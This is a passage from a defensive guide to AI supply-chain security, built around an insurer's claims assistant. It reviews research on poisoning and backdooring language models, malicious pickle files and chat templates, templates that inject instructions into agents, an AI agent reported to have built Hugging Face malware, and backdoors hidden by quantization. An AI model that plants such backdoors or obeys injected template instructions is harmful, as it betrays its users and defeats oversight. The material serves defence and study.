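MITRE ATLAS and NIST AI 100-2 would classify the adapter differently. ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, is organised by an attacker's steps, so a reviewer using it would treat a poisoned model from a supplier as a way of getting in and then look for what the attacker does next. NIST AI 100-2 (2025), NIST's taxonomy, classifies attacks by the stage of a model's life when they happen and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. A reviewer using it would ask whether the adapter's maker controlled the training data or the model itself, and whether the aim was to corrupt answers or to expose private information. OWASP's lists suit a builder who needs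 headings and suggested remedies, while ATLAS is more useful for rehearsing a whole attack and NIST's taxonomy for defining one precisely. Invicti reports that the 2026 OWASP edition maps its entries to nine other frameworks. These include ATLAS and two other NIST documents but not AI 100-2, so a team using NIST's taxonomy will have to match the entries itself.

### Objections to the lists

One complaint is that the lists lack pass/fail criteria. The 2025 supply-chain entry advises builders to vet suppliers carefully and use only trusted ones, but it doesn't define trust or explain how much vetting is enough. Two reviewers could follow this advice and reach opposite conclusions about the same adapter.

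This objection is fair to anyone who advertises an application as having "passed the OWASP Top 10", but the list was not meant as a test. OWASP (2026) describes the new edition as a guide with explanations, attack scenarios and mitigations, and Respan notes that OWASP presents such documents as awareness and guidance, not requirements. OWASP covers testing methods in a separate AI Testing Guide. The insurer can also write its own test for each recommendation. For example, "use integrity checks" could become a rule that the assistant does not start unless the hash of every model file matches the one recorded at testing.

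Respan warns that talking to an application is not enough to test for supply-chain problems or poisoning. A tester also has to see how the team builds the software, where it stores models and how it brings in data. If an outside tester had access only to a chat window, the report should mark the supply-chain and poisoning entries "untested", even if the assistant refused every malicious request. Respan sells tests that work largely through conversation, so this advice runs against its commercial interest.

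Another objection is that the supply-chain entry mixes legal matters with attacks. The 2025 text lists dataset licences and operators' terms alongside malicious adapters, although a restrictive dataset licence can create a legal problem for the insurer without any attacker being involved. This mixing also makes the entry's rank harder to interpret, because a reader cannot tell how much of the concern is about attackers.

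The mixture is useful because OWASP's list is for people deciding what to build with, and a team chooses a component and accepts its terms at the same time. Some terms also affect security directly. In one of OWASP's examples, an operator starts training on customers' data unless they opt out, and the model then memorises sensitive information. If the insurer's fallback provider did this, customers' claims could leak without an attacker tampering with any component. The insurer can keep licences and terms in the same inventory as everything else, but should give them a separate column and ask a lawyer to review them, so that a licensing dispute does not appear in the results as a security breach.

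## Choosing and checking training and retrieval data

Four kinds of data shape the answers of the insurer's claims assistant. Its inventory already lists three: the base model's pretraining data, the 20,000 fine-tuning examples and the store of policy documents. The fourth is preference ratings, in which people compare two answers and mark the better one. The base model's developer probably used these ratings after pretraining.

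An attacker can poison pretraining data by publishing material on the web for a developer to collect. Fine-tuning examples and preference ratings come from a smaller group of people, so the attacker is more likely to be a dishonest labeller or someone who has stolen a labeller's password. A rater could, for instance, prefer the wrong answer whenever a certain phrase appears. Anyone who can edit a document before the insurer copies it can poison the retrieval data. Natanzi and Tang add that an attacker may also reach the data used to test a model, and they recommend test questions that the builder keeps private.

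### Data the model learns and data it only reads

Pretraining, fine-tuning and training on preference ratings all change a model's weights, so deleting a bad example from the dataset has no effect on a model that has already learned from it. The builder has to retrain from a version of the model that predates the bad data, or choose another model.

The model reads retrieved passages when it answers a question but doesn't store them in its weights, so the insurer can stop the harm by removing the document from the store, the search index and any saved copies. Staff would still have to recheck the claims that the assistant handled before the removal. If the insurer uses the assistant's answers as fine-tuning examples, the document's errors enter the weights, and deleting the document no longer removes them.

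Retrieval data is easier to repair than training data, but it is also easier to exploit. An attacker may need to alter only one document if the search finds it, but usually needs dozens or hundreds of poisoned training examples to teach a model a behaviour.

### From web page to training set

Much of the early research on data poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed two ways an attacker could make such changes.

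One attack exploits datasets that list the web addresses of millions of images with their captions, leaving each user to download the images separately. Some of the web domains expire after the list is published, and whoever buys one can put a different image at the old address. At 2023 prices, Carlini and colleagues could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images, for $60. In LAION-400M that is about 40,000 images. To test whether so few images could affect a model, they replaced 1,000 in their own copy and trained a model on it. The model misclassified the image they had targeted in 60% of cases.

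The other route exploits the copies of Wikipedia that many developers train on. Volunteers often remove vandalism within minutes, but Wikipedia publishes complete snapshots on a fixed schedule and copies the articles in a predictable order. An edit made just before an article is copied can therefore stay in the snapshot after volunteers have removed it from the site. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English articles this way, though they acknowledged that editing limits and bans would probably prevent an attack on that scale. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. They made no edits themselves, and they found no signs of the expired-domain attack when they searched two of the image datasets.

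In response, the publishers of six of the image datasets began to include a hash of each image, and the most popular download program gained an option to check the hashes. Three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first release still had no hashes when Carlini and colleagues updated it. They also advised Wikipedia to copy articles in random order, or to hold back each snapshot while trusted moderators corrected it. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness.

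An attacker may not even need to know which pages a dataset will include. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied public comment sections. They found comments on 3.4% of a sample of 181,857 web pages. When they swapped existing comments for poisoned ones in saved copies of the pages, 71.9% survived the conversion to plain text. About 5.5% of those then passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page would end up in the training data:

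0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the dataset would have to try about 190,000. That is a lot of work for a person but feasible for a program. The real success rate could be lower, because Graf and colleagues did not test websites' defences against automated posting and used the filters of only one dataset.

### The 250-document experiment

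Researchers used to describe poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that large models were safer because an attacker would need far more material. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount, making eight set-ups. For each set-up, they trained three models with 100 poisoned documents, three with 250 and three with 500, for a total of 72 models.

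The trigger was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. Gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, but the researchers could measure this effect without further training. They had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict. A value of 50 means that each token was about as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

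With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the largest model trained on about 260 billion:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

If the attack had required 0.1% of the data, the share used in some earlier experiments, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the additional clean text in their training data.

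For the insurer, the fine-tuning experiments matter more. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the amount of clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the set contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That would be between 0.25% and 0.45% of the insurer's 20,000 examples, and a labeller who wrote 1% of them would have written 200.

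These numbers can change with the training setup. Changing the learning rate, which controls how strongly each example alters the weights, raised the number of examples needed for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 20 to 90. Souly and colleagues caution that they tested a narrow range of behaviours and that more complex ones may need more data. They ended their main pretraining experiments before the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, so they could not establish whether the backdoors would survive it.

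### Whether poisoning survives later training

Souly and colleagues did try a small version of that later training on models with a backdoor that made them switch to German. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training nearly eliminated the behaviour in an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. But writing those examples required knowing exactly what the backdoor did.

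In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues reported a tougher test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. When the trigger was ordinary text that a user's request might contain, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the attacker's command for 92.7% of test prompts, and the smallest agent did so for 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads, the largest agent issued the command for only 10.5%.

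These results are less alarming than they look, because a prompt counted as a success if the agent issued the command in any of 32 attempts, and the 0.1% share amounted to roughly 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the largest agent issued the command for 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Souly and colleagues' finding that 250 documents suffice therefore should not be applied to every behaviour. Still, the clean training did not remove the backdoor, and ordinary tests did not reveal it. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

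Graf and colleagues found nearly the opposite relationship with size. They poisoned pretraining data to make models favour one company over a rival, without any trigger. After later training on clean conversations, about 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% remained in one with 1.3 billion. The results do not strictly contradict each other, because the experiments differ in the behaviour, the later training and the measure of success. Clean conversations may dilute a general preference more easily than a response to a trigger they never contain.

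Backdoors from fine-tuning can persist too. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor initially worked every time in models of 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Clean fine-tuning reduced its success rate to 49% in the smaller model and 40% in the larger, but later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, left it at 55% and 44%.

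None of these pretraining experiments used a model with more than 13 billion parameters, so it is unclear how the risk grows in the largest commercial models. Hu and colleagues expect bigger models to be at least as vulnerable, but the trend in their own experiments covers only three model sizes, the largest with 4 billion parameters.

### Five checks, in order

The best time to check data is before training on it. The steps below start with the checks that take the least effort and include freezing a copy of the data early, so that every later check applies to the same files.

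| Check | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Record the source | Staff time, and waiting for suppliers to answer | Bad material inside a reputable source; false answers |
| Save a copy and its hashes when selecting the data | Disk space and minutes of computing | Anything already wrong at that moment |
| Filter and remove duplicates | Engineering time; some good data lost | Poison in varied, ordinary prose |
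| Inspect samples | About eight hours for 500 examples, at a minute each | Rare examples, and bad ones that look correct |
| Train with and without a doubtful source | At least two training runs, preferably several | Behaviour whose trigger is not in the tests |

The record should list who wrote or collected the data, when, and who could change it before it arrived. For pretraining data, reviewing this record may be the only check a builder can make. The insurer can ask the model's developer whether it excluded user comments and how it took its snapshots, and prefer a developer that answers. Graf and colleagues point out that attackers can also study a published data pipeline. Openness still seems worthwhile for a buyer, who would otherwise have no record to check.

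Hashes work best with a saved copy. Carlini and colleagues returned to a dataset of 3.3 million linked images five years after its first download. About 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, mostly because of harmless changes such as resizing. A user who rejected every mismatch would lose most of the dataset, while one who accepted them could let in a replaced image. Saving the files at the time of selection avoids this choice. (The copy should contain only data, because some datasets come with a loading script that could hold hidden code.)

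Filters remove junk and crude attacks, but in tests by Graf and colleagues, removing duplicates did not affect whether poisoned comments survived. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Rewriting removed gibberish but kept about two thirds of the false claims. When a small number of documents is enough to poison a model, a filter also has to be extremely accurate. If an attacker got 5,000 poisoned documents into a collection and the filter caught 95% of them, 250 would remain.

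A comparison between two models is fair only if the data source is the main difference between them. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) matched their clean and poisoned models in design, amount of text and training schedule, then compared perplexity on clean text. This test reveals a general loss of quality but would probably miss a backdoor.

### Checking the 20,000 examples

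Suppose the labelling contractor supplied 12,000 of the insurer's examples and the insurer's own staff wrote 8,000. The team first records the author, date and batch of each example. It doesn't know which replies a hosted model drafted, so it asks the contractor and marks any that remain unclear. It then saves the whole set, records a hash for each batch, and requires a new review for any later change.

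Next, the team removes exact duplicates and searches for words or phrases that appear in dozens of examples, nearly always with the same decision. If a strange phrase occurs in 50 claims and the recommended decision is always rejection, someone should read all 50. This search will not find a trigger that looks normal, such as a common car model, because legitimate claims also contain it.

Reading samples is more useful if the team thinks about what an attacker would want. Suppose the set contains 50 poisoned examples, and a reviewer reads 500 chosen at random. The chance that the sample contains none of them is about:

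(1 − 500/20,000)⁵⁰ = 0.975⁵⁰ ≈ 0.28, or 28%

Now suppose that the poisoned examples teach the model to reject valid claims, and that 3,000 of the 20,000 replies recommend rejection. If the reviewer draws all 500 from those 3,000, the chance of missing every poisoned example falls to about 0.01%, with no extra reading time. The team should also sample approvals of expensive claims, since a fraudster would target those. For both samples, the reviewer needs to know the policies well enough to notice when a fluent, polite reply is wrong.

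Fine-tuning is much cheaper than pretraining, so the insurer can also check the contractor's 8,000 examples by training one model on them and another on the 8,000 from its staff, using the same settings. It gives both models the same few hundred private test claims and reads the cases where their decisions differ. Decisions can also differ between two models trained on identical data, so the team trains each version at least twice to see how much variation is normal. If the contractor's version rejects more claims from one postcode, the team has a specific batch to investigate. If both versions make the same decisions, the test still gives the team little information about rare triggers.

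### Checking the document store

The insurer's policy documents need the same record of sources and hashes, but because they change, the checks must continue after launch. The team should keep each new version out of the retrieval store until a named employee has compared it with the previous one. Software can highlight the changed lines, so a lower payout limit is easy to see. A first version has nothing to be compared with, and older documents whose last editor is unknown have no previous version that can be trusted, so the team should get fresh copies of these from the issuing department.

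Filters can search for planted instructions by looking for text that addresses an AI model, though an attacker can word an instruction in many ways. The team should also compare the text that its PDF converter extracts with the page as a person sees it, because a file can contain text too small or too pale to notice. A false fact is harder to filter because the sentence still looks normal if, for example, someone changes a limit of £5,000 to £500. For figures like this, the insurer can take the limit from its policy database and have the assistant report any document that gives a different figure. This check fails if the same person can edit both the database and the document.

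Natanzi and Tang list further defences for retrieval, including a list of approved sources, labels that show where each passage came from, and checks for outdated documents. The labels are particularly useful to the insurer's staff, who can open the original before approving a rejection if each draft decision shows the passage it relied on, with its source and date. Staff who approve hundreds of drafts a day may stop checking the originals, so the team could occasionally put a document with a wrong limit into a test copy of the store and count how many reviewers notice.

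Testing the effect of a retrieval source takes little work because it requires no training. The team runs the same test claims with and without a business partner's documents in the index and examines every decision that changes. It should repeat this whenever the partner sends a large update. Customers' letters and emails should stay out of the index. The assistant has to read them to handle a claim, but if it also indexed them, one customer's false statement could be retrieved as evidence in another customer's case.

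## Loading a downloaded model without running hidden code

The insurer's staff can read a policy document before the assistant uses it. Opening a downloaded model is riskier because some model files contain hidden code that runs when the model is loaded. That code can read any passwords and keys that the program loading the model can access.

A model's repository (its folder on a hub) can include a chat template and Python scripts as well as weights. An attacker can use any of these, so storing the weights in a safe format blocks only one route of attack.

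### Why loading a pickle file can run a program

Pickle is Python's built-in method of saving objects to a file. PyTorch, a library that many developers use to train and run models, has long relied on it, usually in files whose names end in .bin, .pt or .pth. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and deserialization means carrying those instructions out:

1. Python reads the first instruction, carries it out and moves on to the next.
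2. Some instructions put simple values, such as numbers and text, on a working pile.
3. Others name a function in one of the installed libraries, and Python fetches it. An ordinary model file names the functions that rebuild tensors, the grids of numbers that make up the weights.
4. A further instruction makes Python call the function with values from the pile and put the result back.
5. At the end, Python gives the finished object to the program.

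Pickle itself does not limit which functions a file can name. An attacker can choose one that starts other programs, and Python will call it in step 4. The loading program has nothing to inspect until step 5, when the command has already run. A load that fails with an error may still have done harm, because the error does not undo instructions that have already run.

The hidden code can be short. Rapid7, a security company, analysed malicious files, some of which simply fetched a script from the internet and ran it. *Hugging Face*, a heise online news report on manipulated models, describes some that opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider run commands on the victim's machine.

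Adapters carry the same risk. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a repository of supposed LoRA weights whose two pickle files collected information about the machine, read sensitive files and contacted outside servers. The insurer's team has to check the format of its third-party adapter as carefully as that of the much larger base model.

PyTorch's loading function has a `weights_only` setting that, when on, accepts only tensors, simple values and a list of approved functions. If a file contains anything else, the loader stops with an error. Version 2.6, released in January 2025, turned the setting on by default, which blocks the usual pickle attack. Teams with older versions should upgrade, because researchers found a way to run code in those versions even with the setting on.

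A developer who gets the error can override the new default by setting `weights_only` to False, which again allows a malicious file to run code as it loads. The default also applies only to PyTorch's own loader. Joblib, another tool for saving Python objects, uses pickle too, and its documentation warns against loading files from untrusted sources. The setting also does not cover a repository's scripts and chat template, or unwanted behaviour that the model learned in training.

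### How safetensors avoids the problem

Safetensors is a newer format that stores tensors without any instructions. The first eight bytes of a file give the length of its header. The header is text that lists each tensor's name, number type and shape, and where its data start and end. The rest of the file is raw numbers.

Suppose the header lists a tensor with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, at two bytes per number. Its data should occupy:

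4,096 × 4,096 × 2 = 33,554,432 bytes

The loader checks that the start and end positions are that far apart, then reads those bytes as numbers. The listed tensors must also cover all the data, with no gaps and no extra bytes at the end. The format has no way to name or call a function, so it has no equivalent of steps 3 and 4. An attacker could still exploit a bug in the loading program, whereas pickle lets an attacker run code without one.

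A repository may offer both pickle and safetensors files, and some loaders switch to pickle if they find no safetensors file. The insurer can prevent this by setting its loader to accept only safetensors. 黃 points out in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* that these models still depend on a separate chat template, which an attacker can poison.

### GGUF files and their chat templates

People who run models on their own computers often use GGUF, a format that programs such as llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama can read. A GGUF file contains metadata about the model, a description of each tensor, and the tensor values, in that order. The tensor data contain no pickle instructions, but the metadata can include a chat template and, as Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* notes, system instructions for the model.

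A chat template arranges a conversation and marks which parts come from the user. Developers write most templates in Jinja, a small language with loops and conditions. A sandbox limits what a template can reach. If an application runs a malicious template without one, the template may be able to run commands on the computer.

A sandbox does not help against a template that only adds text. The template processes each message after the user sends it and before the model reads it, so it can insert instructions that the user never sees. It can also insert them only when a particular word appears. Pillar Security (2025), a company that sells AI security products, warned that a hub's page could show a clean template while the downloaded file contained a poisoned one. It reported this to Hugging Face and LM Studio in June 2025, and their responses left users to vet models themselves.

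### Repositories that bring their own Python code

Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, includes code for many model designs. A repository for a model with an unusual design can supply its own Python files and specify in its configuration which ones the library should use. The library runs them only if the developer sets `trust_remote_code` to True.

With that setting on, the repository's code can run before the loader reads any weights, so safetensors offers no protection. A new design may legitimately need its own code, but the setting allows malicious code to run as well. It gives the repository's author the same power as any program's author has when the insurer installs that program.

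| Way in | What sets it off | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Commands in pickle weights | Loading the file | Safetensors, or PyTorch 2.6 or later with its default setting |
| The repository's Python code | Loading with `trust_remote_code` on | Leaving the setting off |
| Commands in a chat template | Formatting a conversation outside a sandbox | A sandboxed template engine |
| Instructions in a chat template | Chatting, sometimes only with certain words | Reading the template, or supplying a reviewed one |
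| A setup script | Someone running it as the model's page suggests | Ignoring the script |

### Three attacks in 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. By 7 May, a copy called Open-OSS/privacy-filter was among the most popular repositories on Hugging Face. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attackers had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but added an instruction to run a script.

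The script printed fake training output while a function named as if it checked files fetched a command from a public website. On Windows, that command led to a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. The attackers could change the command without changing the repository, so comparing hashes of the repository's files would not have revealed a switch to a different attack. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account with nearly the same script.

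The second case began in November, when Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads in total (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026).

Two GGUF models came from an account called Mir2k. Each contained a Windows program after the last tensor, in a part of the file that the software that runs GGUF models doesn't read. On 26 November the account changed the chat templates so that the models began every reply with a command that would unpack and start the program. According to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян*, chatting with the models did not infect the computer unless the user ran the command.

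The other three repositories, from an account called timdedid, targeted AI agents that can run commands, so no person had to copy anything. When a message contained a phrase such as "What is", their templates inserted false system instructions that told the agent to download and run a script. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that the researcher could not recover the script, so its effect is unknown.

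Faisal dates the Mir2k uploads to 22 and 24 November, but HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* dates them to 14 and 16 November. The models were therefore available for either two to four days or ten to twelve days before the attacker changed the templates on 26 November. 黃 describes the first files as clean, but Düzgün found that the attacker planted the hidden program first and later added the template that prompts people to run it. Anyone who downloaded a model before 26 November may therefore have the program without that template.

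Hugging Face disabled all five repositories, but on 29 November KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found one of the timdedid files still available from Ollama's library, with 173 downloads. KIberblick identified the file by its hash, without downloading the model. The insurer could check its own copies the same way after a recall.

An AI system may have been the main author of the malware in the third case. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, a post by the security company JFrog. On 24 November a new account published a repository described as a fine-tuned Llama model. It contained malicious Python code, two malicious pickle files and a template written to escape its sandbox, but no real weights.

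Fourteen seconds after the upload, the malicious code ran on the machine used to create it and sent that machine's secrets to Hugging Face. The secrets included a database password and the key for ARTEX, an agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog concluded with high confidence that ARTEX had built, uploaded and tested the model, but could not identify the person directing the agent.

PyTorch 2.6's default setting would have blocked the pickle files, and the sandbox in Transformers would have stopped the template. Neither protection would have helped a developer who had turned on `trust_remote_code`. Five hours later the account published a second model that had no weights, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. The hub disabled the account's 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a victim.

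### What the counts can support

The scan's result looks very different depending on which repositories it is compared with. Faisal reports that 226,310 of those scanned contained GGUF files:

5 ÷ 3,273,389 ≈ 1.5 per million repositories

5 ÷ 226,310 ≈ 22 per million GGUF repositories

The second rate is more relevant to someone choosing a GGUF file, but neither rate measures that person's risk, because people do not pick repositories at random. The attackers advertised "uncensored" models, which many people look for, so a user who downloads only from well-known developers faces a different risk from someone who tries every new uncensored model.

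A scan also records only what is online when it runs. If five malicious repositories were always available and each lasted a week, about 260 would appear in a year, but a single scan would find at most five. The one-week lifetime is hypothetical, but some attacks are at least that brief. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes a model that its discoverer reported three days after it appeared.

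The total also depends on what a scan counts as malicious. *Canary*, another audit of GGUF models, claims to have found 24 malicious templates among 185,000 models, or about 130 per million. It looks for templates that secretly change a model's answers, even if they never try to run a program. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI, which scans models for Hugging Face, found "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of more than four million models, or nearly 13,000 per million. That count includes files that are merely suspicious.

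Download counts are no better as a measure of victims. They include repeat and automated downloads, and many people who download a file never run it. The count for the five GGUF repositories had risen to 2,807 when Hugging Face removed them, but some of those downloads happened before the Mir2k templates changed. The counts can also be too low, because Hugging Face does not include downloads from Ollama.

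Attackers can fake popularity too. The fake Privacy Filter had about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, but HiddenLayer judged these numbers almost certainly inflated. All but ten of the accounts that liked it had names in one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. Fadilpašić nevertheless equated the downloads with "more than 240,000 computers" in *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face*. In a later campaign, attackers' accounts gave one another some 340,000 stars on GitHub, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*.

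### What model scanners miss

A model scanner examines files without running them. For a pickle file, it can list the functions the file refers to and check them against a list of dangerous or permitted functions. A list of dangerous functions misses any that nobody thought to include, while a strict list of permitted functions raises false alarms about unusual but harmless files.

Both kinds of error occur in practice. Ars Technica (2024) reported that JFrog had found roughly 100 models that took hidden actions when loaded, and that Hugging Face had detected none of them. JFrog considered only ten "truly malicious", because most of the rest seemed to be harmless demonstrations. In Düzgün's tests in November 2026, antivirus programs and pickle scanners missed the malicious GGUF files. The files contained no pickle code, so pickle scanners could hardly have caught them.

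No one can give a single miss rate for these tools, because that would require knowing every malicious model on the hub. Researchers can measure how many known bad files a scanner catches, but the result depends on the files they choose. *Canary* reports no false positives, but that figure comes from its maker and does not show how many bad templates it missed.

Because malicious repositories are rare, even an accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms. A scanner that caught all five of the malicious repositories in Düzgün's scan but wrongly flagged one harmless repository in a thousand would produce about 3,273 false alarms. Fewer than two warnings in a thousand would be correct. Someone would have to check every warning, or users would learn to ignore them.

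The insurer should stop and investigate any warning, but a lack of warnings isn't enough reason to load a model. It also shouldn't assume that a hub removes everything its scanners flag, since the adapter Ali reported was still publicly available after Hugging Face marked it as unsafe.

### How unsafe models reach applications

Flagged models are widespread in public code, as the figures on recalls showed. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* also examined how developers load them. Nguyen and colleagues took 1,156 Python files from 817 projects and traced each flagged model's name to the functions that used it. The recurring patterns they found included no check of a model's hash or origin. Some programs checked conditions before loading a model, but these were practical ones, such as whether the file was already on disk.

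The researchers then looked for places where the code would load a flagged model in a way that matched its known flaw. They found 553, of which 533 involved deserialization. In 272 of these, the developer used a function with no relevant safety setting, and in the other 261, the developer left the setting out or turned it off. Separately, 48 of the loading steps had `trust_remote_code` switched on.

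Some of those 533 may be harmless today, depending on which version of PyTorch each project runs. The study counted calls to PyTorch's loader that omitted `weights_only`, but versions 2.6 and later default to the safe behaviour.

Nguyen and colleagues also linked 68 flagged models to projects that published 185 software packages, mostly container images. But different libraries often use the same few functions to download and load models, so changing one of those functions can protect many projects. PyTorch's new default, for example, protects developers who have never heard of the setting.

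### The loading procedure

The insurer needs to load three downloaded models: the 8-billion-parameter base model, the adapter and the small model that indexes its documents. It should follow the same steps for each, starting before any program opens the files.

The team first chooses safetensors as its file format and sets its loader to reject anything else. If the adapter's maker offers only pickle, the team asks for a safetensors version or looks for another adapter. If the team needs GGUF, it converts the original developer's safetensors files itself. When that isn't possible, a tool such as GGUF Radar, which Düzgün released with the scan, can look for extra data at the end of a file and suspicious instructions in its template. It can also write a clean copy, which will need a new hash.

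Next, to avoid running remote code, the team leaves `trust_remote_code` off and searches its own programs for places where someone has turned it on. It also ignores any instruction on a model's page to run a setup script. If a model cannot work without its own Python files, the team chooses another model by default. Before the team makes an exception, a programmer must read every one of those files, and the insurer then keeps the reviewed copy and uses only that.

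The team then fixes the revision by specifying a commit hash, the identifier Hugging Face gives each saved state of a repository. A loader that requests a particular commit always receives the same files. Without a fixed revision, two of the insurer's servers could have received different instructions from Mir2k on the same day, because the account changed its templates twice, about nine hours apart. The team should download the chosen commit once, record the hashes and give every server that copy. A repository can also take its Python code from another repository, which needs its own fixed revision.

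The team reads the template after downloading the model, because the hub's page may show a different one. Templates normally contain conditions, because they have to treat a user's message differently from the model's reply. A condition that depends on what the user wrote is much more suspicious, as are web addresses, commands and sentences addressed to the model. The team also compares the template with the original developer's version, and can set its application to use its own reviewed copy. Whatever the template contains, staff should never run a command just because a model printed it.

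Finally, the team loads the model on a test machine with no internet connection and no credentials for Hugging Face, the claims mailbox or the cloud account. The machine needs none of these because the download has already finished. JFrog's fake models searched for such credentials and sent them out through Hugging Face, which many companies allow their servers to contact. If a server must stay connected, the insurer can let it download from Hugging Face but block uploads.

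Loading outside material on a connected machine can expose other systems, as a breach at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026), a malicious dataset ran code through a remote-code loader and a template in its configuration. The intruder then collected cloud credentials and moved into several internal systems.

A model that shows no suspicious behavior in a test may still be unsafe. Both the malware in the fake Privacy Filter and the program in the Mir2k files checked whether they were running on a virtual machine, where such tests are often run. The insurer should therefore give the live assistant's model process as little access as the test machine had, and keep the mailbox credential on the separate tool server.

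## Testing model weights for hidden behaviour

Suppose the insurer has followed the loading procedure, and its base model and adapter are safetensors files that run no code. The adapter's weights could still contain a backdoor that makes the model reject certain valid claims, so the team has to test for one.

### How hidden behaviour gets into weights

Most published attacks train the model on poisoned data, as in the 250-document experiment. A user notices nothing until the trigger appears, and may not notice anything even then. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained models to write negatively about one famous person whenever a prompt concerned that person. These models had no secret phrase to find, and a reader could easily mistake their answers for ordinary bias.

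An attacker can also edit a single fact. ROME, the editing method mentioned earlier, finds a layer where the model retrieves facts about a subject, then calculates a small change to one weight matrix there that makes the model give a different answer. In its 2023 PoisonGPT demonstration, the French company Mithril Security used ROME to make GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model, name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. It published the edited model on Hugging Face under a misspelling of the original developer's name. The model's score on a standard benchmark barely changed. A user would notice the error only if they asked about the Moon landing and already knew the answer.

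A malicious adapter puts the same kind of behaviour into a much smaller file. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters that help a 1.5-billion-parameter model recognise prompt injection. He added 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones, using a reference to a technical standard as the trigger. The model classified every malicious prompt in the test as harmless when the trigger came before it. Without the trigger, the model classified 95.7% of the test prompts correctly, the same as with an adapter trained on clean data. A buyer who compared the two adapters' accuracy on an ordinary test set would therefore not detect the backdoor.

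Merging combines several models of the same design, in the simplest case by averaging their weights. If one of them has a backdoor, the merged model may inherit it, perhaps in a weaker form. The user sees a model that performs well but may not know which models went into it.

Quantization means storing weights at lower precision so that a model needs less memory. This rounds the weights, so an attacker can prepare a model that behaves well until someone quantizes it. If a method rounds every weight to the nearest tenth, for example, both 0.26 and 0.34 become 0.3. An attacker first trains a model to behave badly, then retrains it to behave well while keeping each weight within the range that rounds to the same value as before. Researchers at ETH Zurich demonstrated this on language models in 2024. A user who tests the full-precision file sees nothing wrong, and one who later gets strange answers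 from the quantized version will probably blame the lost precision. The insurer should therefore test the quantized file if that is the one it will use.

Because some backdoors survive later safety training, a supplier's assurance that it carried out such training does not settle the matter.

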